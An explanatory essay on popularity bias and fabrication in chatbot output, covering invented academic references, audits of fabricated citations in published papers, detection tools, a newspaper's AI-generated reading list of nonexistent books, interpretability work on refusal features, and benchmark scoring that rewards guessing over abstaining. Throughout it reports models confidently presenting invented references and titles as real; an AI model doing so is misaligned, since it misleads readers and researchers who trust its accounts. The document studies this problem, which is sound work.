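Search-enabled chatbots rarely give exactly the same list twice. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each, from both Germany and the United States. Two answers from the same chatbot put a different item first 32% of the time. The average overlap between their lists, the number of items on both divided by the number on either, was 0.60, as it would be for two lists of eight that share six items. Only a fifth of the prompts were about products, and the rest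 covered subjects such as health and science.

Lists of brands may vary more. Volunteers for the marketing research company SparkToro ran 12 requests for recommendations nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. ChatGPT and Google's AI search each repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that the lists ranged from two or three names to ten or more.

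Despite this variety, small brands do not get a fair chance, because the lists change around a core of famous names. SparkToro also had 142 people write their own requests for headphones. Hardly any two requests were alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. Asking again may therefore bring up a few new products without removing the usual ones. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching to another chatbot changes the list more, especially for open-ended questions.

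Search explains only part of the variation. In Chen and Koudas's data, the queries that ChatGPT wrote for the same question on the same day barely overlapped (0.03). But Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's lists still differed when two answers used the same query and cited the same sites.

Researchers who compare brands must therefore repeat each question, as Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann argue in *Don't Measure Once* (2026). The number of repeats needed depends on how close the brands are. If the item that a chatbot most often puts first leads the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight repeats almost always identify it. If the lead is 10 points or less, eight repeats identify it only about half the time, and 25 do so 60% of the time. Results also go out of date quickly. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites an audit in which the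 pages behind AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% with those from two months earlier, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

### A fair test of search

A fair test would give the same model the same request without search, with its own search queries, and with those queries stripped of any brand names the model had added. Comparing the last two conditions would show how much the added names matter. Replacing the brand names on the retrieved pages would show how much the model relies on a name when it reads the pages. The researchers would also have to repeat every request and check that the model searched when it was meant to.

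The requests should describe what a buyer needs and avoid words such as "popular" or "top". The researchers would also need an independent list of suitable products. Monaco and colleagues suggest an inventory of what is on sale, matched to each request by price and specifications. Product tests would add evidence of quality. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, which has its own accredited laboratory, reports in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that chatbots suggested poorly performing appliances, potentially dangerous items and goods not widely available in Australia.

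With such a list, researchers could compare famous and obscure products that suit a request equally well, and see whether search narrows the gap between them. They should also count how often the chatbot names a suitable product, because search might replace a famous product that doesn't suit the buyer with an equally famous one that does. The slope in *The Popular Get More Popular* would not measure that improvement.

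## Academic references: real, distorted and invented

Anyone can check whether an academic paper exists and look up its authors, journal and year, whereas people may disagree about which headphones suit a buyer. References therefore show more clearly than products do how a model's tendency to recommend famous items relates to its tendency to invent others. GPT-4.1 produced the made-up marketing article mentioned at the start when asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The article was titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" and credited to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora.

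In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) traces parts of this reference to real publications. The title of a 2005 paper by Peter Fader and colleagues begins "RFM and CLV: Using". Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan co-wrote an article on product design, and the journal in the reference exists. The rest of the title, the volume and the page numbers seem to be made up. No paper matches the whole reference, although each part follows plausibly from the one before.

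### A hundred references from memory

Niimi then asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were entirely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had errors in details such as the co-authors or the year, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt let the model leave uncertain details blank but required five papers per topic and no explanation, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know".

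For 81 of the papers that existed, Niimi measured the similarity between the embeddings of the model's reference and the real one. A score of 1 means an exact copy. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, ten times as many citations added about 0.2 to the score. The measure is lenient, since one reference scored 0.80 despite wrong co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers.

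Another of Niimi's comparisons is partly circular. It split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each one 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy. The more-cited half averaged 1.25 and the less-cited half 0.73. But invented papers have no citations, so they automatically fall in the less-cited half. The published averages fit exactly if all 17 invented papers are in that half. In that case, 12 of the 49 papers in the more-cited half had perfect references, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the less-cited half, so a difference remains even without the invented papers.

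Niimi also reports two thresholds. The lower one, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores. The curve is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*)), where *x* is the natural logarithm of the citation count, and it reaches one half when *a* + *bx* is zero. With the fitted values *a* = −2.360 and *b* = 0.523, this happens at *x* = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi had rescaled the scores from 0 for the worst reference to 1 for the best, so the midpoint is halfway between those two scores. A different set of papers could move the threshold considerably.

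The upper threshold, about 1,200 citations, is the lowest citation count among the papers whose references the model reproduced almost perfectly. Niimi describes papers above it as memorised nearly word for word. However, the four errors that Niimi presents in detail all concern papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations, so readers cannot assume that references to papers above the threshold are correct.

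### Why the title comes before the page numbers

In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers.

Niimi attributes this to how often each detail appears in the training data. A blog post or lecture may mention a paper's title and first author, but its volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. The training data can therefore mention a paper thousands of times but include its page numbers only occasionally.

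The results for years do not fit this explanation. Authors usually put the year next to the first author's name when they cite a paper, so a model should learn it early. But the accuracy of the year hardly varied with the number of citations (*r* = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year when the topic was active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and included 2023 as a sample year in its answer template. All four errors described in detail give 2023 as the year for papers from 2020 to 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 perfect references, where the year was right.

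Fame can cause errors when several famous papers resemble each other. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. They wrote "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in 2020, but neither has that subtitle. The subtitle comes from a well-known 2013 survey of representation learning, whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote both of the other papers.

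Apart from such mix-ups, popularity bias and fabrication have the same cause here. Much-cited papers appear in the training data often enough for the model to recall them, but it reconstructs obscure ones from fragments. This is a particular risk for anyone researching an obscure subject, because the model may name a famous paper that fits the subject poorly or build a title from the words in the request. The invented title will seem to fit perfectly because it doesn't have to match a real paper.

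Niimi tested only one model and one field, and used citation counts to estimate how much the model had seen each paper in training. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own tests of ten models, 27% of references on language processing and AI failed a database check, compared with 50% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls.

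### More famous than the papers people chose

Even when models cite real works, these tend to be more famous than the ones human authors choose. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers presented at language-processing conferences in 2025. They showed six models the sentences before and after each gap, the section heading and the paper's title, and asked for a replacement sentence that cited the same number of works. The task is similar to asking for a recommendation when the human answer is known, although the human choice may not be the best one.

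The papers chosen by the models had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by humans. The gap was widest in sentences that used earlier work as support, and much smaller in sentences that criticised earlier work or contrasted it with the authors' own. In these critical or contrasting sentences, two of the models chose papers with 0.88 and 0.78 times as many citations as the human choices. The models also cited work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older in these sentences, whereas human authors tended to cite recent and less famous papers.

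Fabrication could explain part of this difference, because Liu and colleagues could look up citation counts only for references that matched a database. If a model often garbles references to obscure papers, those references drop out of the comparison and the remaining ones look more famous. But then the models with the most unmatched references should also show the strongest bias, and they do not. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest match rate of the six, at 82% compared with 87% for human references, and also the largest citation gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest match rate, at 40%, and in critical sentences it cited less famous papers than people did.

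Earlier studies agree that language models favour well-known papers but disagree about whether they prefer newer or older ones. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* that GPT-4 favoured highly cited papers more than human authors did. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), such experiments also found a preference for newer papers, while *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which ChatGPT preferred older ones.

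The studies may disagree partly because they used different sets of citing papers. The larger follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), used papers from 1999 to 2021, so GPT-4o's training data covered the whole period their references could come from. Liu and colleagues used papers that appeared after their models' training data ended, so the human authors could cite newer work than the models had seen. But that is not the whole explanation, because the models still chose older papers when the comparison covered only work from before the cutoff.

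Liu and colleagues also found that 11% to 17% of the models' citation sentences disputed earlier work or drew a contrast with it, compared with 19% of those written by people. The researchers suggest a link with sycophancy, but no user had expressed an opinion for the models to follow.

In Naser's tests, the typical verified reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields had 50 to 100. The two GPT-5 models had the two lowest failure rates and the most-cited references, with medians above 1,000. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least-cited references, with medians of about 360, and the highest failure rates when Naser accepted looser matches. The other six models showed no clear pattern. Still, a model can lower its fabrication rate by citing mostly famous papers, so a lower rate does not necessarily make it more useful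 for finding obscure ones.

### Why the published rates disagree

Reported rates of reference fabrication by chatbots vary widely. In a 2023 study that Naser reviews, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. Those models are now obsolete, but recent figures vary just as much. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from about 14% to 95% across 13 models. Naser's own rates, also measured without web search, range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

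The number of failures in Naser's data depends heavily on how failure is defined. The ten models produced 69,557 references, and software searched for each one in three databases. It scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. A reference counted as verified if it scored at least 80. The table applies stricter and looser definitions of failure to the same references. The last three rows are calculated from Naser's breakdown of the failures.

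| What counts as a failure | Share of references |
|---|---|
| Score below 80 | 41.7% |
| Score below 65, no probable match | 17.4% |
| Score below 50, little resemblance to a real paper | 4.5% |
| Score below 30, no detectable resemblance | 2.5% |

Depending on the definition, the models were therefore wrong about 42% of the time or invented papers outright 2.5% of the time. Neither figure is exact. Another model searched the web for samples of these references and found 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower. The definition also affects comparisons between models. With the looser cutoff of 65, the range across models narrows to 9.3–23.8%, and GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth.

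The failure rate also depends on what the prompt asks for. Naser reports rates of 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones. The higher rate for recent papers is plausible, since a model has seen them less often or not at all. But both figures are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, and Naser does not explain why, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

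Newer models are not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and all have successors.

### References from chatbots that search

Web search should help, because a model can copy a reference instead of recalling it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference, then checked nine details such as the journal, year and page numbers. The second column combines the three models' results, and the third shows the range between them.

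| Papers | Details correct | References entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Much cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Overall, 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Only 1.8% of the details were fabricated and 10.1% were missing, so the models did not simply invent the other half. The test cannot measure how often the models would invent a paper when asked to recommend one, because the prompt named a real paper. It does cast further doubt on Niimi's result for publication years, since the models gave the right year for 98.7% of the highly cited papers.

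Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The gap between famous and obscure papers fits this view, but there are also fewer web pages about rarely cited papers for a search to find. For recent papers, the search tool made a large difference. Gemini got 83.4% of the details right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

Research agents carry out many searches and write a long report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by two research agents and eight chatbots with search. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By this measure, the research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses and the chatbots invented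 4.8%.

The first figure is misleading as a description of research agents in general, because Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%, less than the chatbots' average. All these systems date from 2024 and 2025. The rates also measure something different from Naser's, since an agent can give a wrong address for a real paper, and the archive misses some pages that did exist.

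A working link does not guarantee a good reference either. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separates three questions: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found fabrication even among citations that the systems had picked from their own search results. The cited pages also tended to come from more prominent websites than the search results as a whole, so systems can still favor well-known sources after their searches have found others.

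### Invented references in published papers

When researchers copy a chatbot's references without checking them, the invented ones enter the scientific record. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for invented ones. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

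The main difficulty is that many real references are hard to find. A title may be missing from the databases because it belongs to an obscure report, or because software read it wrongly. The researchers handled this in four steps:

1. They searched two large databases for every title, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic references and to correct badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
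3. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clear record or that several papers cited.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with its level before 2023, when few researchers used chatbots, and attributed the increase to language models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 139 were in August 2025. The method would attribute the extra 39, or 0.39% of all references, to language models. It could not identify which of the 139 these were, so it would give each one a 28% chance of being a fabrication and could not support an accusation against a particular author.

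In August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were fabricated, as were 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued until the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of recent papers.

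They call the estimate conservative, with some reason, because the check misses real titles with invented authors and invented titles that several papers have already copied. But databases take time to add new publications, so some real papers cited in 2025 may still be missing and count as fabrications, while those cited in 2021 have had years to appear. The researchers report that alternative calculations gave similar results. Fabrication rates were also higher in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports their explanation but does not prove it for any single paper.

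A second audit, in *The Lancet*, found far fewer cases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, puts the late 2025 rate at 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central works out at about 1,400 per 10,000, or 27 times as many.

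Both audits show a steep rise, and much of the gap between them probably comes from their methods. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a standard identifier, which excluded 28.5 million others. It counted a reference only if the identifier pointed to something else and the title could not be found, so its total is closer to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimate the whole problem statistically, and their total includes any ordinary matching errors that became more common after 2022.

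### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also examined the author names in fabricated references on arXiv. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's profile. The researchers whose names did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references.

The method cannot identify individual fabrications, so the researchers estimated this difference indirectly. They gave each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated, based on its month, and then estimated how the credited authors' records changed as that probability rose. This assumes that ordinary matching errors involve the same sort of authors as before. The matching could also exaggerate the difference, since an invented name may be more likely to match someone who has published a lot on the topic.

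The result is still what we would expect from Niimi's explanation, because prominent researchers' names appear more often in a model's training data and the model can attach them to papers those researchers never wrote. The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that chatbots recommended many of these too. If so, the invented references would be a small, visible part of a larger shift in credit toward prominent researchers. But the affected papers came from less experienced researchers on average, and newcomers may cite famous names without a chatbot's help.

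### Reviewers rarely catch them

Fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers, which makes them easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

Invented references also appear in conference papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

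### Checking references against databases

Software can check a whole reference list cheaply. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one large scan with their tool RefChecker at about four cents per paper. But such tools also flag many real references. Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors.

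| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 75% of the real references and 73% of the bad ones, which is no better than chance. It was designed for one conference's paper format, which may explain the result.

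False alarms matter even more outside such a test, because bad references are much rarer there. At arXiv's estimated rate, 1,000 references would include about four fabrications. If Hallucinator performed as it did in the test, it would catch three or four of them and also flag about 390 real references. A tool that wrongly flagged only 1% of real references would still raise ten false alarms for every four fabrications. Using a chatbot as the checker does not solve the problem. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the real references in one test.

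Someone therefore has to check the flagged references by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and found that only 30 were fabricated. Fabricated references still rose clearly at the field's largest conference in their data, from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) retracts another team's main result, its own earlier claim that 17.0% of citations in AI survey papers could not be resolved. The software had run identifiers into the text that followed, lost the spaces in titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references.

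A user without access to a database can ask several chatbots the same question and compare their references. In Naser's tests, 16.5% of titles named by only one model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of titles named by two models and 95.6% of titles named by three or more. But models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so keeping only the references they share would also remove many real but obscure papers.

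### Copying the record instead of writing it

A more reliable approach is to stop the model from writing the reference. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The model searches the database and chooses a paper, but passes on only the paper's identification code. Ordinary software then copies the full record into the reference list, so the model cannot change it.

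Szeider tested this with 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times. The table compares the results with those from web search and from a version in which the model searched DBLP but wrote the reference itself.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
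| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search, the model made the kind of mistakes Niimi describes, such as changing the name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad and making up page numbers. Copying the record removed these errors but hardly affected how often the model chose the wrong paper. The test favoured the database because all 104 papers came from DBLP, and a search there would miss any paper it does not list.

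Models can also use a database to correct references they have already written. When Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references using database records, the share that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision made a correct detail incorrect in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and consulted the database in a single step. Finishing the search before starting the corrections therefore helped.

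Link checking gives similar gains. Rao and colleagues let three models test their own links and replace the broken ones, which reduced the share of broken links from 5–16% to under 1%. The check could not determine whether another 10–20% worked, often because a site blocked automated visits. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

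Databases help much less in deciding whether a real source supports what the text claims. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave AI agents access to a collection of court opinions and asked them to find errors in legal citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B caught every nonexistent case. Like the other models tested, they did worst when the case was real but the text misrepresented it or pointed to the wrong page.

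## A newspaper's summer reading list of books that did not exist

In May 2025, two American newspapers printed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The authors were all real. The list credited *Tidewater* to Isabel Allende and *Nightshade Market* to Min Jin Lee. According to PEN America, Lee said on social media that she had not written a novel called *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing one.

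The list appeared in "Heat Index", a supplement of summer tips that came with The Philadelphia Inquirer on Thursday 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on the following Sunday. Both papers had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, wrote the list. Fortune (2025) reports that he used AI for research and did not check its output. In a statement reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, the Sun-Times said that King Features forbids its writers to create content with AI and had ended its relationship with him.

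Nobody at the Sun-Times had checked the list either. A spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that the company had wrongly assumed King Features would edit the supplement. IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* describes quotations on other pages from experts who also seem to have been invented.

The five real books were *Bonjour Tristesse*, *Beautiful Ruins*, *Dandelion Wine*, *Call Me by Your Name* and *Atonement*. As CBS News points out, none of them was new, and the list dated two of them to the 1950s. A model's training text will include many discussions of *Atonement*, but it can include little or nothing about novels due out in the summer of 2025, because most of their publicity came too late. If Buscaglia asked for new books, the model could fill the list only with famous old titles or invented new ones, and the list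 contained both.

### Why a famous author makes an invented title likelier

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published experiments that may explain the famous names. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, it declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball". The researchers traced the difference to three steps:

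1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
2. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. With the default refusal out of the way, the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce.

To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

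The second step can go wrong because a model can recognise a person without knowing the fact in question. The researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. The features for known names were weakly active in the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too.

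The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

A reading list probably makes the problem worse, although this is an inference from one model and a different kind of question. A request for summer novels contains no unfamiliar name that could strengthen the refusal, and the model is likely to choose a famous author. Allende's name then suppresses the refusal further, and the model can base a plot on her reputation. According to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the list described *Tidewater* as multigenerational, which suits the author of *The House of the Spirits*. Popularity bias in choosing an author can therefore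 lead the model to invent a book, much as invented academic references tend to carry the names of prominent researchers.

### Signals that do not always stop an answer

Later experiments have found similar signals in other companies' models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked 12 open models in Polish about 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Before each answer began, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) estimated whether the name was real. It could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families.

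Only one of the 12 models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer any questions. Brzezinka could change how often it refused by adding or subtracting a single pattern of activity associated with familiarity. Changing the pattern in one direction raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and changing it in the other cut refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. This supports the Anthropic account in a newer model from a different developer. But the other 11 models had a usable signal and answered anyway. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was right only 16% of the time even about the most famous tenth of the names.

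Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model can have such a signal and still answer. They gave ten open models a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about a text that lacked the necessary passage. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

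On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining (saying that one does not know) act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Even multiplying the output of the later parts by 1,000 hardly helped. A small separate classifier that used the activity of both groups chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and it also reduced needless refusals.

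Models vary widely in how often they decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented names of microbe species and were explicitly allowed to answer "NA". GPT-5-nano treated 0.5% of the names as real, GPT-5 2.5% and Llama-3.2-3B 92%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly found that some models declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography.

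In the microbe test, the researchers invented the name and the model only had to identify it as unfamiliar. A model could pass that test and still invent a novel, because it generates the title itself. Pasting the title into a new conversation and asking about it may reveal that the book doesn't exist, but including Allende's name could again suppress the model's refusal to answer.

### Facts that occur once in the training text

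These experiments show how a model comes to answer when it should decline, but not why it lacks the fact or why it still guesses so often after later training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for both. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can reliably state a person's birthday only if it has seen the date in its training text. Einstein's appears there many times, but a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

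A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once in a corpus to estimate how many are missing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. About 20% of further statements from the same sources would then be about people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. A base model imitates the text it has learned from, so it will state birthdays for such people too. Because it has no information about those dates, it will get nearly all of them wrong, so its expected error rate is about 20%.

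The theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate:

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the second and third terms are only 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

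*Innovation* (2026) points out a different weakness in an earlier version of the argument, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The earlier version's general lower limit becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. An additional assumption about the probabilities of those statements removes the problem.

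The theorem applies better to questions about birthdays than to requests for recommendations. It assumes that each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", whereas thousands of novels would be acceptable summer reading. But once a model has written "Isabel Allende" in a list of new books, its task is much more like recalling a birthday, because at most one or two titles would be correct and the model may never have seen them.

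A model could avoid inventing titles by recommending only books it has seen often. Kalai and colleagues review proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones. A list of fifteen classics would have avoided the Sun-Times's error but given readers another generic list. The proofs apply to models that must always produce something, but a chatbot can also abstain or look a title up.

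### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

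Suppose a model's answer has a 40% chance of being correct, and a correct answer earns one point. If there is no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. If an error loses three points, a guess earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average points for a guess at 40% confidence | Confidence at which guessing breaks even |
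|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence, *t*, in the instructions for each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Because the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every setting, by guessing freely when the penalty is small and declining to answer more often when it is large. The researchers want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a few specialised tests of honesty have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

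OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the summary's figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Average points, errors cost 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
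| Average points, errors cost 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average points, errors cost 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. But penalties have a drawback: in the last two rows, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models. A benchmark therefore has to report both a model's accuracy and its error rate.

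### Objections to the incentive argument

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that scoring encourages guessing but argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some error regardless. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. But it would be of little use to someone looking for a novel, so the practical question is how many good answers a developer must give up to prevent a bad one.

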